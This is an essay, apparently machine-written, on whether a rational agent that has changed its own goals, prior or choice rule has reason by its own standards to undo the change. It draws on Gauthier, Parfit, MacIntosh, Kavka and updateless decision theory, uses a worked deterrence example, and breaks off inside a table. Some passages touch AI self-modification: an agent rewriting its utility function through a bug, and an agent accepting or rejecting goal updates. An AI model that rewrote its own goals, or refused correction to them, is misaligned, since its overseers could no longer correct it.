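# Whether changes to an agent's goals, prior or choice rule can be undone by its own standards

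## Goals, priors and choice rules, and what counts as grounds for reversal

In the theory of rational agents, self-modification means an agent changing how it will make decisions later. A program with access to its own source code could do this directly, while people do it slowly and unreliably through training and habit. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly asked which changes a rational agent would choose to make, and have paid less attention to how the agent would judge a change afterwards. Once the change takes effect, the agent judges by different standards. Whether those standards give it a reason to reverse the change may depend on which part of the agent changed.

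Decision theory conveniently divides an agent into what it wants, what it believes and how it gets from these to a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the normative branch as a minimal account of rationality. This account examines how an agent's attitudes fit together and sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. That restriction suits the question here, because an agent can only use its own attitudes to review a change to itself.

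### The parts that an agent can rewrite

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it in a form that shows where each part of the agent comes in:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and x is everything the agent has observed. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a after observing x. U(o) is the number the agent attaches to o.

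The agent's goals are the function U, which ranks the outcomes and fixes how much better one is than another. The size of these differences matters when the agent has to weigh a small chance of something terrible against a large chance of something merely bad. The prior, which enters through P, consists of the probabilities the agent gives to the ways the world might be before taking its observations into account. The choice rule, or decision theory, is the procedure that turns goals and probabilities into a choice. It specifies how to read the hooked arrow, what to do with x, and whether to pick single acts or whole plans. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher James Joyce, treat the main rival theories as sharing the formula but differing in how the arrow is read.

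*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents two models of self-modification. In the first, an agent's actions can replace its future policy, which is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation. In the second, they can replace its utility function. Both models hold the agent's beliefs fixed, so neither covers changes to the prior.

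### Causal, updating and updateless choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause, so an act gets no credit for being a sign of something good. In David Lewis's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the agent assigns probabilities to "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does now. It then averages the value of each act over these hypotheses, using the same probabilities for every act. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, psychological twins reason alike but sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting brings a twin $1,000 more whatever the other does, so two CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each.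 Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how welcome the news of them would be, recommends cooperating, given the same goals and the same beliefs about the twins.

How an agent treats its observations is a separate matter. An updating agent revises its probabilities on evidence and chooses by the revised ones. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent gives red a probability of 1/2 before the first draw, and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn and not replaced. The prior is unchanged, since it already assigned 4/9 to a second red ball after a first. The agent has only stopped giving weight to the cases that the draw ruled out. CDT in its usual form is an updating theory, because the agent picks the act that maximises expected utility given the observations x and an intervention that sets the act.

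An updateless agent carries out the policy that looks best from its prior, whatever it has since observed. According to *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011), before any input arrives the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), where M(f, E) is the probability of the course of events E if the agent implements f. It then selects the best mapping and follows it for whatever input it receives. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. The agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads the predictor asks for the $100. On tails it pays $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. If the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with a certain $100.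 The updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, whereas an updating CDT agent keeps its money because it can no longer get the $10,000.

An updateless agent selects a whole policy, which can earn it more than scoring each act separately. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work first appeared, describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. An early version of the theory, which used the prior to score each act separately, could choose $10 whichever way the coin landed. Scoring whole policies leads the agent to choose $20 in both cases. The prior an updateless agent plans from can also be open to revision, as it is for the agents that Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose in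 *Open-minded updatelessness*.

### The undo option

Suppose an agent has rewritten one of its parts and is then given an undo option that would restore the original. The option always works, uses no resources, and leaves everything else as it is, including what the agent has observed since the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formally models a similar choice, in which every action includes a decision to accept or reject an update to the agent's goal, and the agent plans knowing that it will pursue the new goal after an update. With the undo option, the update is the restoration of the old part. The agent has to predict what it would do once restored, then rank the result against that of keeping the change.

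An agent offered the chance to undo a change ranks the result by the standards it has at the moment of the offer. Everitt and colleagues show why the choice of standards matters with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility function to 1 for every outcome. If the agent scores the future by the function it will have, the rewrite is a perfect success. If it foresees the effects and scores them by its current function, it leaves the bug alone, because the rewrite would make it a worse chess player. An agent considering an undo has already changed, so its current standards are the new ones, and its earlier views count only as far as those standards give them weight. It has grounds for reversal only if undoing the change ranks strictly higher than keeping it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses the same threshold for self-modification in general.

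A change may persist because the agent is unable to reverse it, regardless of whether its standards favour reversal. *EvoUndo* (2026), which deals with language-model agents that edit the software around them, treats reversal as an engineering problem. The agent must have kept enough information about its earlier state, and because a model writes both the edits and the programs for undoing them, only trials can show whether recovery works. According to *Layered Mutability* (2026), restoring an agent's character file may bring back the old instruction but leave the memories that the agent formed under the new one. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) discusses commitments to retaliate and distinguishes whether an agent should adopt a disposition it cannot later revoke from whether revoking it would be rational if the agent could. Assuming that the agent can undo a change removes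 the practical obstacle but does not settle whether undoing it would be rational.

Wanting to reverse a change, like being able to, is different from having grounds to. MacIntosh considers the suggestion that to form an intention is to stop reflecting about what to do when the time comes. An agent that worked this way would not consider an undo option, even if its goals and beliefs favoured taking it. Another agent might want to take the option because of an arithmetic mistake. An agent has no grounds for reversal only when correct reasoning from its current goals, probabilities and choice rule would not rank restoring the old part above keeping the new one.

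An agent can have grounds for reversing a change without thinking the change was a mistake. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, which MacIntosh retells, someone offers you $1 million if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you briefly ill, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. The money is a reason to have the intention but not a reason to drink. Similarly, a benefactor could pay an agent to restore its old goals or choice rule. The agent would then have instrumental grounds for the reversal, meaning that it happens to serve the agent's current goals, even though the agent still thought the change was good. An agent has grounds on the merits when the change is a mistake by its current standards.

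The line between the two can look thin, since an agent that maximises expected utility judges everything by results. A workable test is to strip away every effect of the reversal except those that come from the agent's having the old part again and acting on it. Bribes and threats drop out. If a reason to reverse remains, it is a reason on the merits. A change is entrenched when the changed agent has no reason of that kind, even if it would sell the change for the right price. (Reflective consistency, which the Alignment Forum defines as a decision system's ability to approve the construction of similar systems, is a related idea about successors.)

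The decision to make a change should also be judged separately from the decision to keep it. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), David Lewis insists on judging the intention to retaliate and the later retaliation "each on its own merits". He argues that opposite answers about the two are consistent because they are about different things. The same holds for a rewrite and its reversal. Even if an agent was right to change itself, it could also be right to change back later.

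### A case of deterrence

A small example allows the different changes to be compared on equal terms. It is based on the paradox that Kavka (1978) drew from nuclear strategy in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. An agent faces one possible attacker. The agent loses nothing if no attack comes, 10 if it is attacked and does not retaliate, and 20 if it is attacked and retaliates, since retaliation repairs none of the damage and adds a further loss of 10.

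The attacker is either responsive or undeterrable. A responsive attacker correctly predicts whether the agent would retaliate and attacks exactly when it would not. An undeterrable attacker always attacks. The agent does not know which type it faces and assigns probability p to the undeterrable one.

| | Responsive attacker (probability 1 − p) | Undeterrable attacker (probability p) | Expected value | Value at p = 0.2 |
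|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known retaliator | no attack: 0 | attack and retaliation: −20 | −20p | −4 |
| Known non-retaliator | attack, no reply: −10 | attack, no reply: −10 | −10 | −10 |

Retaliating is the better policy whenever −20p is greater than −10, or p is below 0.5. The LessWrong entry makes the same point with an example in which Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Alice benefits from being someone who follows through as long as Bob is unlikely to steal from such people, because she then rarely has to carry out the threat, which would leave her worse off.

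Once an attack has come, restraint has a value of −10 and retaliation −20, whichever type of attacker is responsible. A known retaliator can infer that its attacker is undeterrable, since a responsive one would not have attacked, and there is nobody left to deter. An updating CDT agent with these goals therefore holds back. A responsive attacker foresees this and attacks. So the agent is a known non-retaliator from the start, with an expected value of −10.

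*Devil's bargains and the real world* points out that there is no paradox if the agent can deter by pretending it would retaliate, or if retaliation would serve some further purpose, such as protecting its reputation. We therefore stipulate that the attacker sees through bluffs and that no future opponent is watching.

The attacker makes its forecast after any self-modification, so a rewrite that it can detect changes the forecast. Even an agent that counts only the effects of its acts then has reason to become a retaliator, since at p = 0.2 this raises its expected value from −10 to −4. It would have no such reason if the attacker had already made its forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that, under CDT, an agent should give up CDT for future dilemmas of this sort but keep using it in those already under way.

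The agent can make sure it will retaliate in several ways. It can change its goals, for example by coming to value punishing attackers enough to outweigh the extra loss of 10. It can keep its goals and adopt an updateless choice rule, which at p = 0.2 selects the policy worth −4 and carries it out when the attack comes. It can also change its prior, for example by replacing 0.2 with another number. Or it can change none of these and acquire only a disposition to retaliate, which may or may not agree with what it thinks rational.

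After each of these changes, the agent can face the same test. An attacker strikes, and the agent gets an option to undo the change before it responds. If it restores its original goals and choice rule, it will hold back and the loss will be 10 on the original scale. If it stays a retaliator, the loss will be 20 on that scale. The responsive attacker also predicts this choice, so it treats an agent that it expects to undo the change and then hold back as a non-retaliator.

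## Changing only the disposition to choose: Gauthier's case for keeping it and the case for dropping it

An agent that changes only its disposition keeps its goals and its prior, and need not change its mind about which acts are rational. In the deterrence case, it becomes a known retaliator while still preferring restraint after an attack. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to act on such a disposition even when the act itself leaves the agent worse off. If so, the agent would have no reason to revert. His critics reply that the agent should drop the disposition once it stops being beneficial. Gauthier later withdrew much of his defence of threats, but not his defence of assurances.

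### Why an agent might keep a costly disposition

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells a story from Hume about two neighbouring farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. One farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's. Once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing, because he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where his reputation among his old neighbours will not matter. If he always picks whichever act will have the best consequences from that point on, he cannot sincerely offer to return the help. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and so does not help him, and each harvests alone.

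Gauthier's remedy is constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone who has the same disposition, even when cheating would benefit it more, and otherwise pursues its own advantage. MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Preference's Progress* why this disposition beats the obvious alternatives. Agents that always cheat never win the cooperation of constrained maximisers, while agents that cooperate with everybody miss gains that a constrained maximiser takes. The argument assumes that others can read an agent's disposition, as the attacker can in the deterrence case, well enough that pretending to be a constrained maximiser is a poor substitute for being one.

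Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, finds an argument in Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* that is stronger than simply inferring that an act is rational because it was rational to acquire the motive behind it. Gauthier assesses dispositions before acts. A disposition is rational if an agent with it can expect at least as much utility as it would get with any other. An act is rational if it accords with a principle that a fully rational agent would be disposed to follow. Darwall calls this link the Inheritance Principle, because acts inherit their rationality from dispositions. If the principle is correct, a critic cannot argue that the disposition to retaliate is irrational because retaliation is irrational, since the rationality of retaliation itself depends on the disposition.

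Gauthier supports this ordering by arguing that a way of deliberating affects an agent's life through the acts it selects and through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. He concludes that the rational way of deliberating is the one with the best overall effect. On his view, an act can be rational because this way of deliberating selects it, even if another act would be better for the agent when the time comes to act.

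Gauthier applies this to Kavka's toxin puzzle. Most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into their mouths in the morning, if that were the only way to convince the donor and win the million dollars. Deciding to drink gets the same money without the uncomfortable night. Those who call the drinking irrational leave the agent with "the task of outwitting her own rationality". On his view, someone who already had the money and was then offered an undo option would have no reason to take it, because the urge to revert comes from a way of deliberating that would have left them without the million.

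Gauthier originally extended this argument to nuclear retaliation. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. David Lewis disagreed, judging the intention and the retaliation separately. Gauthier answered that people who accept deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied that such policies require only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. In the deterrence case, the gain comes from a responsive attacker predicting retaliation. Retaliation takes place only when the attacker is undeterrable and the prediction has done no good.

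### When must the disposition pay?

Different dispositions can pay at different times, so Gauthier has to specify when a disposition must pay for it to be rational to act on it. Parfit distinguishes three answers:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that this would make our lives go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
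- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now.

He tests them on two people who share a desert island and cannot deceive each other. One has a bomb, always carries out her threats, and tries to use them to enslave the other. The other protects his freedom by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats whatever the cost. She knows he has done this, so he can reasonably expect to benefit. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. According to (A), it is rational for the man to ignore this threat and die, since he had good reason to expect the disposition to benefit him. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later moved to (B), which avoids it because the man no longer has reason to believe that becoming a threat-ignorer made his life go better.

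Parfit then supposes that becoming a threat-ignorer once saved the islander's life, perhaps because he would otherwise have obeyed a fatal order. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better on the whole, so (B) again implies that he should keep the coconut and die. Someone might reply that death is hardly worse than slavery, so in the last variant a rescue party has landed on the beach, and the islander will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. The past benefit is as large as before, so (B) still implies that he should let himself be killed. Only (C), which depends on what the disposition is doing for him now, gives a different answer.

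If the islander had an undo option, taking it would lead him to hand over the coconut. Where a version makes it rational to ignore the threat, it gives him no reason to take the option. Where it does not, his ordinary interest in staying alive decides the matter. Assuming that life after giving in is worth living, the verdicts are:

| When the disposition must pay | Fatal threat | With a past rescue | With a past rescue and a landing party |
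|---|---|---|---|
| (A) When acquired, as far as one could tell | keep | keep | keep |
| (B) On the whole, past and future together | undo | keep | keep |
| (C) At the time of acting | undo | undo | undo |

Parfit thinks that even Gauthier would have to allow the islander to give in to the threat once the rescue party lands. It would be in the islander's interests to have a further disposition to lose any disposition that becomes disastrous, so on Gauthier's own theory it would be rational to act on it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the woman with the bomb can read the islander's character. If he had the further disposition, she would have seen from the beginning that he would give in to any sufficiently serious threat. The further disposition is in his interests after she has made the threat, but it was not when he was trying to discourage threats. Whether it is rational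 to act on it again depends on when a disposition has to be in the agent's interests.

Adopting (C) would deal with the island cases, but Gauthier would lose his defence of promise-keeping. Being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating agreements. But when the time comes to keep one, they may have no new agreement in prospect and be able to break the old one secretly. It would then be better for them to lose the disposition just long enough to break the promise.

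Version (C) also has a strange consequence, which Parfit shows with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he unlocks his safe, and may kill the whole family even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, and since the man cannot call the police, the robber has less reason to kill anyone. While drugged, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that these acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so that the acts only do harm. On Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they result from a disposition that benefits the man at the time.

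Darwall suggests that the Inheritance Principle covers only dispositions to follow a principle of conduct, and the drugged man is not following one. That may answer the robbery case, but it does not answer the island case, because ignoring all threats is a principle of conduct.

The robbery case also shows that acting irrationally is not always a reason to reverse the disposition behind the act. Until the robber leaves, the man would be foolish to take an antidote, however crazy his acts are, because the disposition is protecting his family. In the deterrence case, the disposition has no such benefit once an attack has come. Its only remaining effect is the retaliation, so keeping the disposition is exactly as bad for the agent as retaliating.

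### Gauthier's retreat from threats

Gauthier's 1994 position is close to (B). He held that it is rational to honour an assurance if, when the time comes, you expect honouring it to leave you better off than if you had never given it. The farmer who is leaving for Florida passes this test, since helping his neighbour in return still leaves him better off than harvesting alone. So does a buyer who offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50, provided it is worth the price to him. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, fails the test and may break the promise.

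Failed threats do not normally pass either. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it go to ruin if the other stops contributing. The other stops anyway. If the first farmer carries out his threat, he will have no usable lane. If he had never made it, he would be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers. He made the threat because he believed it was his best course, and he now knows that it was not. Someone whose assurance has won the other person's help has made no such discovery.

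By this test, the agent in the deterrence case should not retaliate, because retaliating leaves it with −20 and it would have had −10 without the disposition. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat, because it cannot intend to do what it expects to have no reason to do.

The test also rules out some useful assurances. Gauthier imagines that exchanging help with a neighbour would be worth 8 to him with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. That averages 6.4, compared with the 5 he gets if nobody helps. If he were unlucky, he would have been better off giving no assurance, so he would not honour it. He can therefore make only a conditional promise, to return the help if his luck is good. That offer is worth 8 on average to his neighbour, who gets 9 by not helping and so declines.

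Gauthier then softens the restriction by allowing an agent to adopt a policy of making and carrying out threats. The agent compares how it fares if it carries out a failed threat with how it would have fared with no policy. Suppose it faced ten attackers in turn, each undeterrable with probability 0.2, and would lose 100 in total if it never retaliated. If the first attacker strikes and the agent retaliates, it loses 20 and can expect to lose 4 against each of the other nine, for a total of 56. This is less than 100, so retaliating passes the test. An "apocalyptic" threat would still fail the test, because the agent would lose more by carrying it out than it could gain from the whole policy.

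The agent still cannot make a one-off threat. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, objects that this protects the agent from an unlikely disaster but exposes it to a certain one, because an agent that cannot threaten will be attacked. In the deterrence case, it gets a certain −10 instead of an expected −4. Gauthier acknowledges this drawback, but he thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who follows it will do best as judged from every point in time.

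### The reversion argument

MacIntosh has a more general objection, which applies to assurances as well as threats. It assumes that the agent's goals stay the same, that the other party can read its disposition, and that they will have no further dealings. The argument runs as follows:

1. A disposition is rational to have if having it serves the agent's goals better than having any other.
2. Before the other party acts, a constrained disposition meets this standard, because the other party sees it and cooperates or refrains from attacking.
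3. After the other party has acted, the disposition can no longer influence them. All it can do is make the agent perform a costly act.
4. The same standard, applied to the same goals, now favours a disposition to maximise directly.
5. If rational acts are those that flow from rational dispositions, it is now rational to cheat, or to refrain from retaliating.
6. The other party can foresee this, so the constrained disposition brings no benefit in the first place.

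The agent may have known every possible effect of the disposition from the beginning and learned nothing surprising since, but the useful effects are now in the past.

MacIntosh considers several ways to repair Gauthier's principle and finds a problem with each. One counts an act as rational if it fits a commitment that the agent benefited from making for that choice. But once the other party has acted, the agent benefits from making a second commitment, to cheat, before choosing. Another requires the disposition to be the best one overall, but which disposition is best from then on also changes when the other party acts. A third treats a commitment as binding if the agent had to make it to get some earlier advantage. The agent also has to commit to cheating to get the advantage of cheating, so at best it has two conflicting obligations.

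The argument depends on letting the latest assessment of a disposition override the earlier ones. MacIntosh grants that if Gauthier's principle counted only the disposition that it paid to adopt before the other party acted, cooperation might be both free and rational. Gauthier once suggested to him in correspondence that an agent whose commitments lapse like this does not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others know that its commitments are empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that the agent cannot fix this by changing how it chooses while its goals stay the same, because it will go on using those goals to assess its dispositions. (His own remedy is to change the goals.)

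MacIntosh's argument is convincing on the narrower question of reversal. An agent that has changed only its disposition still judges an undo option by its old goals, and by those goals the act it is now disposed to choose is a loss. Gauthier could reply that the agent has also come to judge its acts in a new way, but that is a bigger change than acquiring a disposition.

Making the disposition permanent would solve the practical problem, since other people could then rely on it, but MacIntosh argues that it would not make the act rational. The principle that favoured adopting the disposition still favours abandoning it later, but the agent is unable to do so. MacIntosh compares such a disposition to an irremovable exoskeleton that would push the agent's finger onto the retaliation button. Putting on the exoskeleton could be rational, but the retaliation would then be compelled rather than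 voluntary.

Parfit argues that what it is rational to do does not depend on whether our own dispositions stop us from doing it. This is his answer to the objection that an agent cannot be irrational for failing to do the impossible. If the islander cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut, that may excuse him from some criticism, but it does not make his death a rational choice. A permanent disposition of this kind is not entrenched, because the agent has reason to undo it and lacks only the means.

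### The deterrence case with an undo option

Suppose the agent has acquired the disposition to retaliate, is attacked, and unexpectedly gets the option to undo the disposition. Undoing it leaves the agent better off by 10. This gain comes entirely from the agent's acting as it did before the change, so the agent has grounds on the merits for reversing the change. It can do so and still think it was right to adopt the disposition, given what it knew then.

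If a responsive attacker already knows that the agent can undo the disposition, the disposition does not deter it, and the agent is no better off than if it had never changed. Before an attack, at p = 0.2, the agent would give up as much as 6 in value to remove the option of undoing it, because removing it raises the agent's expected value from −10 to −4. After an attack, the agent would give up as much as 10 to get the option back. For an agent with these goals, the disposition deters only if the agent cannot undo it. An agent that could undo it but would choose not to would need a reason beyond those goals.

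### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen tries to supply such a reason with his theory of resolute choice. The theory addresses dynamic choice problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes as cases where a series of choices serves an agent badly even though each choice looks sensible when the agent makes it. A resolute agent adopts a plan and then follows it in its later choices. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988) takes up Gauthier's claim that it is rational to adopt a cooperative disposition, and separates it from his account of which cooperative arrangements are fair.

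According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen asks the agent to stick to a plan only if the agent can defend the plan both when it makes the plan and when it has to act on it. The defence is that planning coordinates choices over time and so saves resources that the agent values at both times.

The toxin puzzle seems to meet this condition. Both in the evening and the next morning, the agent prefers a million dollars and a day's illness to no money and no illness. In the deterrence case, the plan to retaliate looks good in advance, but after an attack the agent is worse off than if it had never made the plan. The plan has neither prevented the attack nor saved any resources, so the agent cannot defend it when the time comes to act. A resolute agent should therefore take the undo option, as it should by Gauthier's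 1994 test.

Even in the toxin puzzle, resolve may not remove the grounds for reversal. In the morning, the person compares drinking the toxin with never having won the money, but the only options left are the million with a day's illness and the million without it. Some further change has to explain why the person does not choose the better option. There are two readings of that change, and on both the agent has changed more than its disposition. On the chapter's account of McClennen, the rule that the agent adopts also shapes its preferences, which would mean that its goals have changed. *Shall We Be Resolute?* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2009) presents Gauthier and McClennen as replacing the standard form of rationality with a constrained one, which would mean that the agent's choice rule has changed.

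### A new disposition or a new theory of rationality

Parfit uses S for the standard self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. He uses G for Gauthier's theory, on which an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is best for the agent. On both theories, an agent should become a retaliator when that would benefit it. The theories differ only on whether it is rational to retaliate after an attack. An agent can therefore acquire the disposition while continuing to believe S. It accepts the risk of one day acting irrationally in order to make an attack less likely. If it can undo the disposition after an attack, it has good reason by its own standards to do so.

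Gauthier doubted that an agent could form the intention to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational. The agent might first have to accept G. Parfit points out that the robbery is one exception, and that drugs or hypnosis might produce the disposition in other cases. Changing the belief may be no easier, since it is hard to believe something only because the belief would be useful.

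At first Gauthier tried to argue for G by starting from S. Accepting G would be better for us, so by the standard of S it is rational to accept G, and he concluded that G is the correct theory. Shelly Kagan, in a letter to Parfit, objected that this argument fails whether or not S is true. If S is true, G must be false, because the theories are incompatible. If S is false, the fact that accepting G is rational by its standard is no evidence for G. Nor does the usefulness of believing G show that G is true, because a useful belief about rationality can be false. Gauthier himself imagined a demon that rewards people for holding false beliefs of this kind.

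Gauthier later argued for G directly, and Darwall thinks this version escapes the objection because it begins with an ideal of the rational agent and does not rely on S. But Gauthier defines the ideal agent as one whose dispositions best satisfy its desires. If satisfying desires makes a disposition rational, it is hard to see why acts should not be judged directly by the same standard. Darwall concludes that the two halves of Gauthier's view are in tension.

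Unlike an agent that has merely acquired a disposition, one that has nevertheless come to believe G no longer judges retaliation by S. Kagan's objection to how it reached this belief therefore does not by itself give it a reason to hold back. Whether it takes the undo option depends on which version of Gauthier's view it has accepted. If it believes (B) or (C), it will undo the disposition after a single failed threat, because the disposition has not benefited it on the whole and is not benefiting it now. If it believes (A), it will keep the disposition and retaliate, because it judges the act by what it could reasonably expect when it became a retaliator and ignores what the attack has since revealed.

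## Changing the goals: the case that no grounds for reversal remain

An agent that acquires a disadvantageous disposition but keeps its goals can still judge by those goals that the disposition was a mistake. If it changes its goals instead, it loses that standard. The argument that it then has no reason to reverse the change grew out of a debate about nuclear deterrence, in which Kavka asked whether a good person could sincerely threaten something terrible.

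### Becoming worse in order to threaten

Kavka considers an agent that can probably prevent a terrible and unjust offence only by really intending to retaliate in a way that would harm innocent people. The intention would very likely prevent the offence. The retaliation would do about as much harm as the offence, or less, and if the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. His example is a nation that relies on nuclear retaliation to deter a rival. It fears that the rival would discover a bluff through leaks or espionage, and it knows that retaliating after a surprise attack would kill many millions of civilians and might wipe out humanity.

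Kavka argues that it is right for this agent to form the intention to retaliate, since so much is at stake and the agent will probably never have to act on it. But a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention. To intend an act rationally, an agent must be disposed to do it because of how it sees the reasons for doing it, and this agent sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. It can pledge to retaliate, but that is only an attempt to form the intention. Kavka concludes that it may be right for a good agent to corrupt itself by becoming someone who gives the wrong weight to certain reasons, for example by caring more about retribution than about protecting the innocent.

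The agent could not do this just by deciding to. It would have to start some process, such as a programme of re-education, and let outside influences mould it. Kavka compares it to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Strategists had already suggested making threats credible by handing the decision to vengeful people or automatic machines. Kavka adds that the agent could hand it to its own altered future self.

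Kavka touches on reversal when he considers an agent that is already partly corrupt and intends to retaliate. He argues that it can be wrong for such an agent to reform because it would lose the intention that is preventing the disaster. Once an attack has come, that objection disappears, and the agent should, by its original moral standards, reform before it does any more harm. Kavka assumes that his agents know when an act would be wrong, but he notes that a corrupted agent may be an exception, so it might not see that it should reform.

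David Lewis accepts that self-corruption can be the right choice. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, he imagines good men who see that their country needs vengeful defenders and volunteer to become evil. They are good first and evil afterwards, and Lewis sees no need for an overall verdict. He compares them to someone who makes the supreme sacrifice of giving the Devil his soul so that seven other people will be saved. This person becomes a real hater of God, since "the Devil will not be cheated". If his heart stayed pure while he burned, he would still love what he had given up and could wish for it back. As a hater of God, he might want the pain to stop, but he would not want to love God again.

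### Wanting retaliation for its own sake

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that the altered agent is irrational at all. He keeps the ordinary view that a rational choice is one that best serves the preferences the agent has when it chooses, but applies it to preferences as well as acts:

1. Before any attack, the agent wants to keep harm to a minimum. The best way to do so is to become an agent that would rationally retaliate.
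2. Retaliation is rational only for an agent that prefers it.
3. The agent should therefore change its preferences, so that it still wants to minimise harm except after an attack, when it would rather retaliate.
4. If an attack comes, the agent serves its new preferences by retaliating.

The reversion argument against Gauthier assumes that the agent keeps assessing its dispositions by the same goals. Here the agent's goals have changed by the time of the attack, so the argument does not apply.

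MacIntosh separates the reason for acquiring a preference from what the preference is for, in reply to the objection that the agent adopted its new preference only as a tool and should discard it once it has failed. An agent that wanted retaliation only as a means of preventing harm would lose interest in it once an attack had come, and its enemies would know this. To deter them, it has to want retaliation as an end. That want survives the failure of the deterrent, even though the agent acquired it for instrumental reasons. The agent no longer has the unrestricted aversion to harm that would have given it a reason to revert. It also has no reason to regret the change, because it now judges its decision by a retaliator's values.

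A thoughtful agent might still be uneasy to discover that its new goal is justified only by goals it has given up. Kavka, a referee for the paper, similarly asked why it should matter whether any preference is satisfied if each is justified only by an earlier one. MacIntosh answers that things matter to an agent simply because it has basic preferences for them. One person may be born with a taste for chocolate and another with a taste for anything but chocolate, and neither needs a justification. It is reasonable to keep a preference unless having a different one would serve the current one better. On this view, learning where a goal came from gives the agent no reason to drop it.

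A more serious objection is that some things are objectively worth wanting. If retaliation is objectively bad, then adopting a preference for it because the preference is useful looks like adopting a belief because one has been paid to. MacIntosh doubts that there are such facts about value, and adds that even if there were, an agent could recognise them without caring about them. The second reply settles the question of reversal even if the first fails. A critic may be right that the agent now wants something bad, but the agent has grounds to change back only if its present goals include wanting what is objectively good.

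The agent might also suspect itself of inconsistency because it hates every kind of harm except one. MacIntosh recommends the smallest change that works. In the toxin puzzle, that means you still avoid nausea, except for the nausea you had to commit to in order to win the million dollars. You used not to care about the difference between this nausea and any other, and now you do. That is a change of mind over time, but you still treat like cases alike, since you would want to drink again if someone repeated the offer. If you could undo the change in the morning, with the money already in the bank, you would refuse, because you now prefer to drink the toxin and undoing the change would lead you not to.

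Kavka called changes like this corruption, and MacIntosh agrees in some cases. An agent is irrational if it acquires a tendency to act against its preferences, or if it adds a desire to retaliate and acts on it even though its other desires outweigh it. It is also irrational if it changes its beliefs to deter others, because beliefs should be based on evidence. But if an agent has revised its preferences so thoroughly that they rank retaliation highest, MacIntosh thinks it has gone wrong only by the standard of its old preferences, and those favoured the revision.

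The two philosophers also disagree about how the change would happen. Kavka thinks that even an ideally rational agent would have to get itself rewired, while MacIntosh thinks its preferences would shift as soon as it saw the advantage, much as beliefs shift with new evidence. This affects how hard the new goals are to acquire, but not how the agent views them once it has them.

### The deterrence case with the values exchanged

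The simplest way to make this change in the deterrence case is to swap the values of an attack with retaliation and an attack without it. The agent still likes peace best, but if attacked, it now loses 10 if it retaliates and 20 if it does not.

| | By the old goals | By the new goals |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no reply | −10 | −20 |
| Attack and retaliation | −20 | −10 |
| Expected value of being a known retaliator (p = 0.2) | −4 | −2 |
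| Expected value of being a known non-retaliator | −10 | −20 |

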